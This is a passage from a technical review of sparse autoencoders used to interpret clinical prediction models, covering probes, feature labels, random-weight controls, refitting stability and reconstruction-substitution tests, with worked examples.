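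Even at that depth, some features are exceptions. Warfarin accounted for 84% of one sixth-layer feature's activation, and other anticoagulants and a clotting test made up the rest. On INSPECT, another feature responded mainly to normal sodium results.

The ICML study used a language model to describe the features and concluded that the record model had learned clinical categories distinct from the ICD system. Some individual features appeared to match known syndromes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues, 2026) also matched features from three EEG models to a clinical taxonomy. If a record model's categories differ from the ICD's, comparing features with diagnosis codes will undervalue some features that describe patients accurately.

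Wesp and colleagues had a vision-language model describe each feature from five of the images that activated it most, then tested the descriptions. A second copy of the model saw the same images and had to pick the right description from five. It succeeded for 83 of 100 features from DINOv3 and 70 of 100 from BiomedParse, where guessing would give 20. The test was fairly lenient, because Wesp and colleagues chose the 100 features that scored highest for coherence and drew the wrong descriptions at random from other features. The right description might be of a head scan, for example, and the other four of abdomens. The images included no pathological cases, so the descriptions cover anatomy, scan type and demographics rather than disease.

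O'Neill and colleagues had a language model use each feature's label to predict which further passages would activate the feature. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted activations that were right with the share of real activations that were predicted. A perfect score is 1. In the medical SAE, the feature for infectious mononucleosis scored 1.00 and the one for taste sensations 0.94. But a GemmaScope feature for the articles "a" and "an" also scored 0.94, slightly more than the medical SAE's feature for the heart's chambers. Another medical SAE feature, which O'Neill and colleagues call a "lapse feature", scored 0.97. It was active for prolapse of a heart valve and prolapse of the uterus, which share a word but have little in common medically. A high score means that the label predicts when the feature is active, whether or not the feature corresponds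 to anything a clinician would care about.

### A probe on the sparse code is a new predictor

When researchers train a logistic regression on s, they create a second model:

q(s) = σ(u·s + a)

Probing studies fit the weights u and the constant a to the patients' outcomes, without using the original prediction head. If that head is linear, feature i contributes sᵢ(g·dᵢ) to the original logit, as before, but sᵢuᵢ to the probe's logit, and uᵢ need not equal g·dᵢ.

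Respiratory failure has no effect in the version of Mrs Hale's model whose head has the weights (0.8, −0.6). With the same constant as before, −1, her logit is 0.8 × 1.3 − 0.6 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2, and her predicted chance of heart failure is 45%. If respiratory failure often precedes heart failure in the hospital's data, a probe trained on the sparse codes will probably give it a positive weight. With probe weights u = (0.8, 0.7, 0.5) and constant a = −1, her exact code, (1, 0.5, 0), gives a logit of 0.8 + 0.35 − 1 = 0.15 and a chance of 54%. The probe might well be the more accurate of the two models, but it bases its prediction partly on respiratory failure, which contributes 0.35 to its logit and nothing to the original model's.

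Training the probe to match the original model's predictions, instead of the outcomes, would bring its weights closer to the model's own use of the features. But if two features nearly always occur together, the probe could put weight on the one the model doesn't use and still match almost every prediction. If the model has a linear head, one can compute feature i's effect on the output directly, without a probe, as g·dᵢ, where g is the head's weight vector and dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction.

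The gap is wider in FlatASCEND because the model has no mortality score to explain. It predicts the next event in the record and the time until that event (*FlatASCEND*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026). The logistic regression on the sparse code was a new mortality predictor, and its AUC measures how well one can predict mortality from FlatASCEND's vectors.

A probe can perform well on data where the model itself predicts poorly, as happened with eICU. Sainsbury and colleagues trained FlatASCEND on MIMIC-IV and applied it to eICU without adapting it. In the companion paper, a version with a vocabulary of 220 events had a perplexity of 6.3 on MIMIC-IV and 776 on eICU. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next event, and a model that treated all 220 events as equally likely would score 220. FlatASCEND's predictions on eICU were therefore worse than uniform guessing, largely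 because diagnoses are about 12 times as common in those records. Yet after the cut-off, the sparse mortality probe did better on eICU than on any other dataset, with an AUC of 0.871. An explanation of that probe would reveal very little about why FlatASCEND predicted the events it did.

Wesp and colleagues also trained their own classifiers on frozen representations, so their study had no original clinical prediction to explain. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) set out to build a new predictor. They fitted an SAE to a frozen pathology model and identified the sparse features that best distinguished two sets of images of the same prostate tissue. They set those features to zero and trained a classifier on the rest to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. The classifier's weights directly show how it combines the sparse features, but they would not explain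 a relapse predictor already trained on the dense vectors.

### Information that a model holds without using

Even when a model makes the prediction being studied, finding information in its representation doesn't show that the prediction depends on it. Barez and colleagues note that a representation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later steps never access. Researchers have often preferred linear probes partly because they hoped to avoid this problem. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey, describes the belief that a linear probe reveals features the original model uses, while a more complex probe may infer features the model doesn't use.

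Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a network's representations encode a property that is useless for its task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. They then trained a small nonlinear probe to recover the tense of other sentences from the networks' representations. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the same network trained on equally many ordinary pairs and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from pretrained word vectors. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for that type of network fell to about 61%.

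The clinical equivalent would be a heart failure model trained only on patients without kidney failure. It could not have learned to use kidney failure in its predictions. But if its vectors for diagnosis codes came from an earlier model, a probe might still find kidney failure in v, and an SAE might have a feature for it. This problem is especially likely in models pretrained on whole records, such as FlatASCEND, because they have to represent many events that are irrelevant to any single outcome.

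Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, started with a linear probe that detects whether the language model Gemma-2-9B is processing a true or a false statement. They ranked an SAE's 16,384 features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's answer, "True" or "False", responded to each. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one. Removing features that ranked high in both changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed about 1%.

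On statements not used in the ranking, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. The features favoured by the probe therefore had some effect, but their alignment with the probe was a poor guide to the size of that effect. Probes can also miss parts of a model that do affect its output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects. Replacing some parts of the middle layers changed the model's answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from those parts. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from parts that no longer affected the answer.

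Labels are similarly limited because they describe when a feature is active, not what the model does next. Sainsbury and colleagues tested FlatASCEND by inserting a drug into patients' records and having the model generate the events that followed. Adding a steroid raised the generated glucose levels, as it does in real patients, and the effect was half as large when they shuffled the earlier events in the record, so the model's predictions depend on the individual patient's history. But adding insulin also raised glucose, probably because doctors give insulin to patients whose glucose is already high. A clinician who saw an active feature correctly labelled "insulin" would expect it to lower the predicted glucose, and could be wrong.

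Among these clinical studies, the ICML paper offers some of the most direct evidence that a model uses its features. Its researchers applied activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with a value from another run of the model to see what changes. Patching a feature in one layer measurably affected features in later layers, and the researchers describe pathways through which simple features combine into syndromes. Because patching intervenes on the model itself, it can show causal effects that probes and labels cannot. However, these results link features to other features, and a clinician who wants to know why the model predicts that a patient will die needs a link from the features to that prediction.

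## Random controls and repeated fits

Most studies judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs v, how well its labels fit and what a probe can recover from its code. These measures are informative only if an SAE would score badly on them when there is nothing to find. Researchers have checked this by fitting SAEs to models with random weights and by fixing parts of the SAE at random values. They have also refitted SAEs from different random starts to see which features reappear.

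### Scrambling the model's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced the parameter-randomisation test. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's decision. The test replaces the classifier's trained weights with random ones and draws the map again for the same image. This erases what the classifier learned, so a map that describes what it learned should change. If the map still outlines the object in the picture, the method is probably responding to the picture alone. Passing the test is a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

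The test needs adapting for SAEs because a scrambled encoder places patients in an unrelated space, where Mrs Hale's old kidney direction has no meaning. Researchers fit a new SAE to the scrambled model and compare its overall score with that of the SAE fitted to the trained model. If the scores match, a high score is no evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. The two SAEs may still have found different things, though, and the trained model's SAE may have found something the model learned.

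### Trained and untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this comparison on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They randomised the models in three ways:

- They took Pythia as it stood before its first training step.
- They replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights.
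- They did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for individual tokens (words or parts of words).

They also wanted a case in which any sound score should fail, so they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

For each SAE, they sampled 100 features and had a language model write a label for each one. The language model then saw passages with some tokens marked and used the label to judge whether the marks showed where the feature was active. In the largest model, the AUCs for these judgements overlapped between the trained and randomised versions, while the version with fresh random vectors stayed near 0.5. Explained variance was also broadly similar for trained and randomised models. In the smallest models, the randomised versions had lower label scores, which fits earlier work on a one-layer transformer where such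 scores distinguished trained from random models.

Heap and colleagues found that trained and randomised models still differed at every size in how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In randomised models it was generally smaller and did not grow, so most features responded to one token or a few. Simple features can score as well as abstract ones because a label such as "the word *kidney*" is easy to write and verify. Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are insufficient, but they explicitly do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

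### The missing control for patient records

Nobody appears to have published this control for a patient-record model. The nearest clinical example is from Wesp and colleagues, who tested an untrained copy of the image model BiomedParse. Probing distinguished this copy from the trained model, but explained variance did not.

An untrained record model might be harder to expose, because its input already consists of clinical concepts. Take a patient with one visit, and let x be the list of ones and zeros that marks the codes entered. Let the columns of M be the vectors for the codes, chosen at random, and let R be a random matrix that stands in for the later layers. Then

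v = R(Mx) = (RM)x

The representation is still a sum of a few fixed directions, one for each code in the chart, which is the structure an SAE is designed to find. With enough features, the SAE could find the direction for 584.9, and a language model would correctly label it "acute kidney failure". Heap and colleagues use the same algebra to suggest why random language models give readable features. Their small simulations suggest that random nonlinear layers can also preserve such structure, though they leave open how much of the effect this explains.

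The explanation from such a model would follow the patient's chart closely but would not depend on anything learned in training. Because it reflects the record, it would satisfy the most literal reading of Hu and colleagues' claim, but it would be useless for explaining a trained predictor.

Work on chess models gives some reason to expect trained and untrained record models to differ. Heap and colleagues cite work in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They suggest that single words already correspond to concepts, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, depends on the positions of several pieces. A diagnosis code, like a word, already corresponds to a concept. An interaction between a drug and failing kidneys depends on several entries in the record, so an untrained model would be less likely to have a feature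 for it.

Sainsbury and colleagues found that features in deeper layers of FlatASCEND respond to more types of event. Trained Pythia models show a similar pattern, which is indirect evidence that the deeper features reflect training. However, a transformer mixes events even when its weights are random, and only an untrained copy of FlatASCEND would show how much of the pattern comes from this mixing. Probing for mortality would need the same control, because event frequencies alone outperformed the sparse code on MIMIC-IV.

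### Randomising the SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the SAE without altering the model. They began with artificial data built from known directions. Each vector had 100 coordinates and was a sum of about 20 directions out of 3,200, all chosen at random. The SAEs had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active per vector, so in principle each direction could have its own feature.

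In the more realistic version of the data, the most common directions were active in about 6% of vectors and the rarest in about three per million. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, while TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were common ones. The most common 8% of directions accounted for about 55% of all activations and roughly the same share of the variance. An SAE can therefore reconstruct the vectors well while missing almost all the rare directions, which is consistent with the argument about rare diagnoses.

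Rarity is only part of the problem. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three types recovered almost none and still explained about 67% of the variance. In clinical studies, Sainsbury and colleagues chose TopK, while Wesp and colleagues chose Matryoshka SAEs, one of the types that did worse here. This ranking may not hold for patient data, because the artificial directions were independent, whereas diagnoses occur together. Korznikov and colleagues also found no comparable advantage for TopK on real language models.

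For real models nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. Each baseline restricts either W, the weights that compute the sparse code, or the dictionary D:

- The frozen decoder fixes the dictionary D at random directions. The SAE can learn when to use each direction but can't change where it points.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction in D move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees.
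- The frozen encoder fixes W at random values. What each feature responds to is then set in advance, and the SAE learns only the activation threshold and the dictionary.

They scored these SAEs on explained variance, interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. The probing score is the accuracy of the best single feature at identifying a concept, such as a person's profession, and guessing gives 0.5. The editing test swaps feature activations to change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that other facts stay the same. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active features, fitted to the twelfth layer of Gemma-2-2B.

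| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Across two language models, three layers and two types of SAE, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The paper's summary concludes that the baselines match trained SAEs, because they scored 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline does as well on both. "Close" would be a fairer description than "match", though the differences in probing and editing are small for SAEs that are supposed to have learned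 the model's own features.

The interpretability scores were 0.87 for the baseline and 0.90 for the trained SAE, where guessing again gives 0.5. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a label describes when a feature is active, and the encoder decides that. Both decoder baselines train the encoder freely. The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Let r be a feature's random starting direction and u a true feature of the model at right angles to it. The rules allow the SAE to learn

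d = 0.8r + 0.6u

which has a cosine of 0.6 with u. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A soft-frozen feature can thus point substantially towards something real. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which leaves room for a component of only about 0.31 along u, the editing score fell to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637. These falls are modest, so the freedom to turn cannot explain all of the baseline's success.

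The frozen encoder is a stricter test of labels because random weights determine what each feature responds to. About 30% of its features still had interpretability scores above 0.7. With 73,728 features, some random directions will match a recognisable concept by chance.

Learned features have a clearer advantage on some tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) tested whether SAE codes can match corresponding symbols across collections. A random encoder with the same number of features and nearly the same average number active did not reproduce the result, which the paper attributes to the learned features. The match in sparsity was imperfect because 11% of the random features were never active on the calibration sample.

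For clinical data, *ECG-InterpBench* includes a random-dictionary control. It fitted SAEs to six pretrained models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs). For each of 49 measurements, such as heart rate and QRS duration, it used training data to pick the feature that correlated most strongly with the measurement, then computed the correlation in other patients. Depending on the model, the average correlation was between 0.265 and 0.342 for SAE features and between 0.190 and 0.290 for features from random dictionaries of the same size. The SAE average was higher for every model, but the random features reached 71–87% of it.

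More surprisingly, the best single coordinate of the original vector did better than the best SAE feature for all six models in the same comparison, with correlations between 0.301 and 0.421. Some coordinates track a measurement even though there is no reason for coordinates to carry clinical meaning. But the researchers also trained linear readouts for the measurements, then shifted either SAE features or original coordinates to change one readout by a set amount. In the five models where they could make this comparison, shifting SAE features disturbed unrelated readouts less. Because the researchers trained the readouts themselves, this result concerns how cleanly a feature separates measurements, not what the ECG models predict.

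### Refitting from another random start

An SAE can beat a random dictionary and still learn features that depend on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) fitted SAEs to the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only those starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize the average cosine, once using the encoder vectors and once using the dictionary vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

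By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, fitted to Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared 30%. Adding more fits increased the share of features with a match only slowly. With nine SAEs fitted to Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one SAE had no match in the other eight.

Many unshared features had good labels. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The feature matched to it in the other SAE responded to something else, and the cosine between the two was only 0.10. A clinician therefore can't infer from a convincing label that a second fit would contain the feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

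Larger dictionaries and a larger number of active features reduced the overlap between fits, while longer training increased it. ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty agreed more across fits than TopK SAEs did. A small clinical dictionary, such as the 256 features in ExtraCare, might therefore be more consistent than the dictionaries measured here, but testing this would require repeated fits to patient data.

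In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) asked whether the features that fail to return across fits matter. They fitted 96 TopK SAEs to one layer of GPT-2 and counted a feature as returning in another fit if that fit contained a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of features returned in at least 95% of the fits, and about 10% returned in at most 5%. Longer training reduced this unstable share only to about 8%. These results are more favourable than those of Paulo and Belrose, partly because the matching rule is looser. It uses only the dictionary and lets several features match the same partner.

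They then removed features and fed the reconstruction back into GPT-2. Removing unstable features damaged its predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely those are active. The unstable features mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. This suggests that unstable features matter little to the average prediction, but they could still matter for a patient with an unusual disease, because a feature that matters greatly to a few patients adds little to an average over everyone.

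Stability also distinguished trained from random models better than label scores did. When Gerasimov and colleagues fitted SAEs to a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but many features still had labels that scored well. Refitting an SAE to both a trained and an untrained record model would apply the same test to patient data and take little compute.

The clinical evidence on refitting comes from *ECG-InterpBench*, which fitted 450 SAEs on each of two collections of ECGs, covering the six models at five depths with five dictionary sizes and three random starts. For each pair of starts, it matched up to 256 of the most active features from each SAE one to one. On 100,000 ECGs from the hospital behind MIMIC-IV, the average cosine between matched features ranged from 0.293 to 0.378 across models. These are average similarities, so they can't be compared with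 the 30% for Llama, which is a share of features. They may also understate the agreement, because a feature's true counterpart could lie outside the 256. But they are far below the 0.7 that the language-model studies require for a match.

### Different features in the same subspace

In the ECG analysis, the researchers also compared the subspaces that the selected features span, meaning all the vectors one can build by scaling and adding those features. The overlap between subspaces from different random starts ranged from 0.702 to 0.778. The model with the least reproducible features had the most reproducible subspace, and vice versa.

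Gerasimov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2, where individual unstable features rarely reappeared but together occupied much the same region in every fit. To see whether geometry alone could cause this, they built artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. An SAE can divide such a crowded region in many ways that reconstruct the data about equally well.

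A small example shows what this would mean for a patient. Suppose one SAE has three features that point along the axes of a three-dimensional space, labelled kidney, respiratory and liver failure. A second fit gives the directions

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3

No direction in the second dictionary has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the first, so the two SAEs share no directions under the 0.7 rule. Both dictionaries still span the whole space. A patient with v = (3, 3, 0) has the code (3, 3, 0) in the first SAE and (4, 1, 1) in the second, and both SAEs reconstruct v exactly.

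If the head's weight vector is g = (1, 0, 0), only kidney failure affects the prediction. In the first SAE, the kidney feature contributes 3 to the logit and the others contribute nothing. In the second, the three features contribute about 2.67, 0.67 and −0.33, which also add up to 3. The prediction is the same, but the first explanation has one feature that raises the risk, while the second has two that raise it and one that lowers it.

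A reproducible subspace is therefore evidence that an SAE does not invent its content, but the individual features, which are what clinicians read, may still depend on the fit. *ECG-InterpBench* recommends the subspace as the more stable unit of interpretation, though a subspace of up to 256 dimensions is hard to name.

The benchmark also gives no chance level for its overlap figures. Random 256-dimensional subspaces of the 768-dimensional space would score about one third on a common measure, the average squared cosine between two subspaces. If the benchmark uses this measure, its figures are well above chance. But any method that minimises reconstruction error will favour the directions in which ECG vectors vary most, so two fits could share a subspace for that reason alone. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, would be a more demanding baseline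 than random subspaces.

These results are the best support so far for the claim by Hu and colleagues, provided "model parameters" means the SAE's own parameters. The features an explanation lists can depend on the SAE's random initial weights. None of the experiments shows that training the SAE with the predictor would fix this, because none compares that approach with fitting the SAE afterward.

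### Features for discovery

Some uses of SAEs don't require the features to belong to the model. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are good tools for finding concepts nobody thought to look for, and cite work that used them to find which concepts in a headline predict how many people engage with it. Such a hypothesis is about headlines, so it can be tested on them whatever the language model does with the concept. They consider SAEs poor tools for acting on concepts a researcher already has in mind. For this they cite a study of 113 classification tasks, in which classifiers trained on SAE codes did no better than classifiers trained on the original vectors, and they point out that a reconstruction can't hold more information than the vector it came from.

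Holland and colleagues apply this approach to patients in Glyph. They tested 604,185 pairings of an SAE feature with a diagnosis made one to four years after an abdominal CT scan. After a strict correction for the number of tests, 4,463 associations remained, involving 397 features. They then applied the frozen SAEs to new patients. In held-out patients from the same hospital, 69% of the associations held, and at a second hospital, 74% did. At a group of hospitals in other states, where they could test only the features from scans and reports, 55% held.

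Holland and colleagues labelled one feature as cirrhosis with varices, and it predicted primary liver cancer in all four groups. Each increase of one standard deviation in its activation multiplied the odds of the diagnosis by between 1.64 and 2.55. For 21 outcomes, they also compared the ten strongest features with the ten strongest clinical markers from the published literature. In new patients, 65% of the features' associations held, compared with 41% for the published markers.

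The random controls do little to weaken findings like these. Once the SAE's weights are fixed, a feature is a measurement like any other, and its link with liver cancer can be tested in new patients even if the feature has no good label. The feature with the most associations in Glyph responds to a pattern around the liver and bile ducts that the researchers could not fully characterise. More than half of its 96 associations remained after adjustment for likely confounders, compared with 27% of associations overall.

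Random starts raise a different problem for discovery, because one fit may miss features that another finds. Holland and colleagues fitted one SAE for each type of data, and a second fit might have missed some of the 397 features and found others. Replication at another hospital tests the association, not whether a new SAE would find the feature again. A marker found by only one fit can still be real, which is a reason to run several fits and pool the results.

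Peng and colleagues also propose using SAEs to find spurious correlations in existing predictive models, but the defence does not apply to that use. An auditor who finds a feature for a hospital's scanner type has learned something about the data, but does not yet know whether the model relies on scanner type.

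## Replacing the representation with its reconstruction

The substitution test is one way to check whether a model relies on what an SAE has found. It feeds the reconstruction v̂ to the rest of the model in place of the representation v and measures how much the output changes.

### Running the test

For each patient, the test has four steps:

1. Run the encoder on the record, and store v and the model's ordinary prediction.
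2. Compute the sparse code s from v, and rebuild v̂ from s.
3. Pass v̂ to the rest of the model in place of v, with every weight unchanged.
4. Compare the new prediction with the ordinary one.

For Mrs Hale, whose SAE shrinks both of her active features, substitution lowers the predicted chance of heart failure from 62% to 57%. A model that scores hundreds of diagnoses or thousands of words needs one number for the whole change, and researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the original distribution over outcomes and Q is the new one, then

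KL(P‖Q) = Σ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ/Qᵢ)

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Mrs Hale has two possible outcomes, heart failure or no heart failure, so

KL = 0.62 ln(0.62/0.57) + 0.38 ln(0.38/0.43) ≈ 0.052 − 0.047 = 0.005

The divergence is measured in nats, or in bits if the logarithm has base 2. A fall from 7% to 2% is also a change of five percentage points, but its divergence is about 0.039 because the risk has shrunk to less than a third of its original value. The order also matters, so a rise from 2% to 7% gives 0.026.

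Many studies report the increase in cross-entropy loss instead. This loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the model gave to what happened. Changes in individual patients' predictions can cancel in this average. Suppose two patients develop heart failure, and the model had given them chances of 60% and 80%. If substitution swaps the two figures, the loss stays the same although both predictions have moved by 20 percentage points. KL divergences can't cancel, but their average can still hide a rare failure. If 99 patients' predictions don't change and the hundredth patient's divergence is 1, the average is 0.01.

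An SAE can easily get a perfect score without being sparse. With 256 features for 128 coordinates, it could use one feature for the positive values of each coordinate and another for the negative values. It would reconstruct every v exactly, but about 128 features would be active for each patient, and none would be easier to interpret than the coordinate it copies. A substitution result therefore means little without the number of active features.

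### Changing only the loss

Braun and colleagues used substitution to train SAEs as well as to judge them. They froze GPT-2 small and fitted SAEs with the same architecture, the same initial dictionary of 46,080 features and the same amount of web text, but with three different losses. Let y be the model's original output distribution and ŷ its output after substitution. Let aₖ and âₖ be the activations at a later layer k before and after substitution. The losses were:

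- **Reconstruction:** ‖v − v̂‖² + λ‖s‖₁
- **Output:** KL(ŷ, y) + λ‖s‖₁
- **Output and later layers:** KL(ŷ, y) + λ‖s‖₁ + β Σₖ‖aₖ − âₖ‖²

The reconstruction loss gives an ordinary post hoc SAE, and the other two losses give end-to-end SAEs. Because the model and the data stay the same, the experiment isolates the effect of omitting the model's output from the SAE's loss. The table compares three SAEs at the sixth layer that worsen GPT-2's predictions by similar amounts. GPT-2's cross-entropy loss was 3.139 when no reconstruction was substituted.

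| What trains the SAE | Active features per token | Features in use overall | Increase in GPT-2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

For the same increase in GPT-2's loss, the post hoc SAE needed about two and a half times as many active features as the SAE trained on the output alone. When Braun and colleagues held the number of active features equal, the end-to-end SAEs raised the loss by less than 45% as much as the post hoc SAE did. Giving the post hoc SAE a larger dictionary or twice the training text made no noticeable difference. Results were similar at layers 2 and 10, and in a much smaller model trained on simple stories.

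GPT-2 also contains a real case like the two-direction example. At layer 10, the direction of greatest variance corresponds almost exactly to extreme activations at the first token of a text. Braun and colleagues replaced the value along this direction with one from a different text at all tokens except the first. This changed the output by a KL divergence of only 0.01, the smallest change among the 30 leading directions. Yet the post hoc SAE reconstructed this direction faithfully and had a cluster of 593 features pointing partly away from it. The SAE trained on the output and later layers had two features in the same region.

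This is good evidence that the mismatch between variance and importance degrades SAEs in practice, at least in GPT-2. The comparison somewhat favours the end-to-end SAEs, since they are scored on nearly the same quantity they were trained to minimise. Braun and colleagues reply that an explanation should account for the model's behaviour, so it is reasonable to optimise for that directly.

The experiment gives less support to Hu and colleagues' proposal to train the SAE alongside the model. GPT-2 stayed frozen throughout, so the improvement came from a different loss.

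### A different route to the same output

Even when the output matches, the model's later layers may have computed it differently. For example, a reconstruction in a model of patient records might omit kidney function and exaggerate age just enough to keep the predicted risk of death the same. An explanation based on that reconstruction would give the wrong reason for the prediction.

Braun and colleagues found signs of this in the SAE trained on the output alone. At every later layer, its activations were much further from the originals than those of the post hoc SAE. At layer 6, its reconstructions had on average 31% of the original length at tokens after the first. GPT-2 rescales activations before using them, which can make such shrinkage harmless to the output, but the overall pattern remained after correcting for scale. Two output-only SAEs with different random seeds also learned quite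 different features, which suggests that many sets of features can produce the same output.

Training the SAE to match the later layers' activations as well brought those activations about as close to the originals as the post hoc SAE did. The features became similar across seeds again, and the SAE trained this way still needed far fewer of them. But the added term is a squared error, so it favours high-variance directions in the later layers, and Braun and colleagues concede that it may encourage less important features. Similar activations make it more likely, but do not prove, that the model processes the reconstruction in the same way as the original. A clinical model that passes v straight to a linear head has no later layers to match.

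Post hoc SAEs are not necessarily stable on patient data either. Sainsbury and colleagues found that only 21% of post hoc features at FlatASCEND's sixth layer matched across three random seeds with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The share was 42% at the input layer, where many features detect one type of event.

### Later work on output-based training

The 2024 experiment was an early result on small language models, and later work has made its implications less clear. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs on reconstruction and added the KL term only for the last 25 million of 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, this matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active features, but did worse with 20. Overall, the short final stage removed 20–50% of the loss added by replacing the representation with its reconstruction.

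Karvonen also found that a very restricted, rank-2 correction to the SAE's weights achieved more than half the improvement. Much of the avoidable output error therefore seems to have a simple source, and repairing it does not require a new dictionary. This weakens the case that reconstruction training finds fundamentally the wrong features.

Fully end-to-end SAEs also scored lower on several tests of individual features, despite having a similar effect on the model's loss. One of these tests checks whether editing features can change one fact about a city without changing others. Karvonen suggests the lower scores may arise because end-to-end training has to process whole passages in order, so each batch contains closely related activations. The features might also be closer to the model's real computation but harder to interpret with current tests. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*,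 a 2026 review, lists the better trade-off between sparsity and loss and the instability of the output-only version.

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, froze the SAE and made small adjustments to the language model around it, so that its output with v̂ came closer to the original output with v. This removed 30–55% of the added loss. With seven SAEs in one model, where the errors compound, it lowered the loss from 7.83 to 2.78 nats. But the adjustments change the model being explained. For a hospital auditing a predictor already in use, a good score after such adjustments would be little evidence about the predictor itself.

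### A certificate based on substitution

A substitution test measures the change on one sample of data. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, ask whether such measurements can support a guarantee about new data. They derive a certificate, an upper limit on the original model's average loss, from how the model behaves with v̂ substituted.

They first run the SAE on calibration text and collect every feature that appears in any sparse code. This is the feature pool. On separate evaluation text they then measure three quantities:

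- R, the model's loss when it receives reconstructions built only from features in the pool;
- ε, the average absolute difference between the original model's loss and its loss after ordinary substitution;
- η, the share of inputs whose sparse codes need a feature outside the pool.

The original loss can exceed the loss after substitution by at most ε on average. Restricting the SAE to the pool changes nothing unless a feature is missing, and then it changes the loss by at most Δ, the width of the range of possible losses. With an allowance for the limited sample, this gives

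original model's loss ≤ R + ε + Δη + 2Δ√(ln(3/δ)/2N) + Δ√(ln(6/δ)/2N)

where N is the number of evaluation sequences. The limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal set δ to 0.05. They assume that the evaluation sequences are independent draws from the same distribution as future inputs, and that the model, SAE and pool are fixed beforehand. The loss must also have a finite range, so they average each prediction with a uniform guess over the vocabulary.

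For an SAE at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B and 10,000 sequences, R is 6.21 bits, ε is 0.92, the missing-feature term is 0.05 and the sampling allowance is 0.75, which add up to a limit of about 7.9 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate "non-vacuous" if it is below the loss from uniform guessing, which is 17.0 bits here. The limits for GPT-2 small and Gemma-2B, 8.3 and 7.7 bits, were also non-vacuous.

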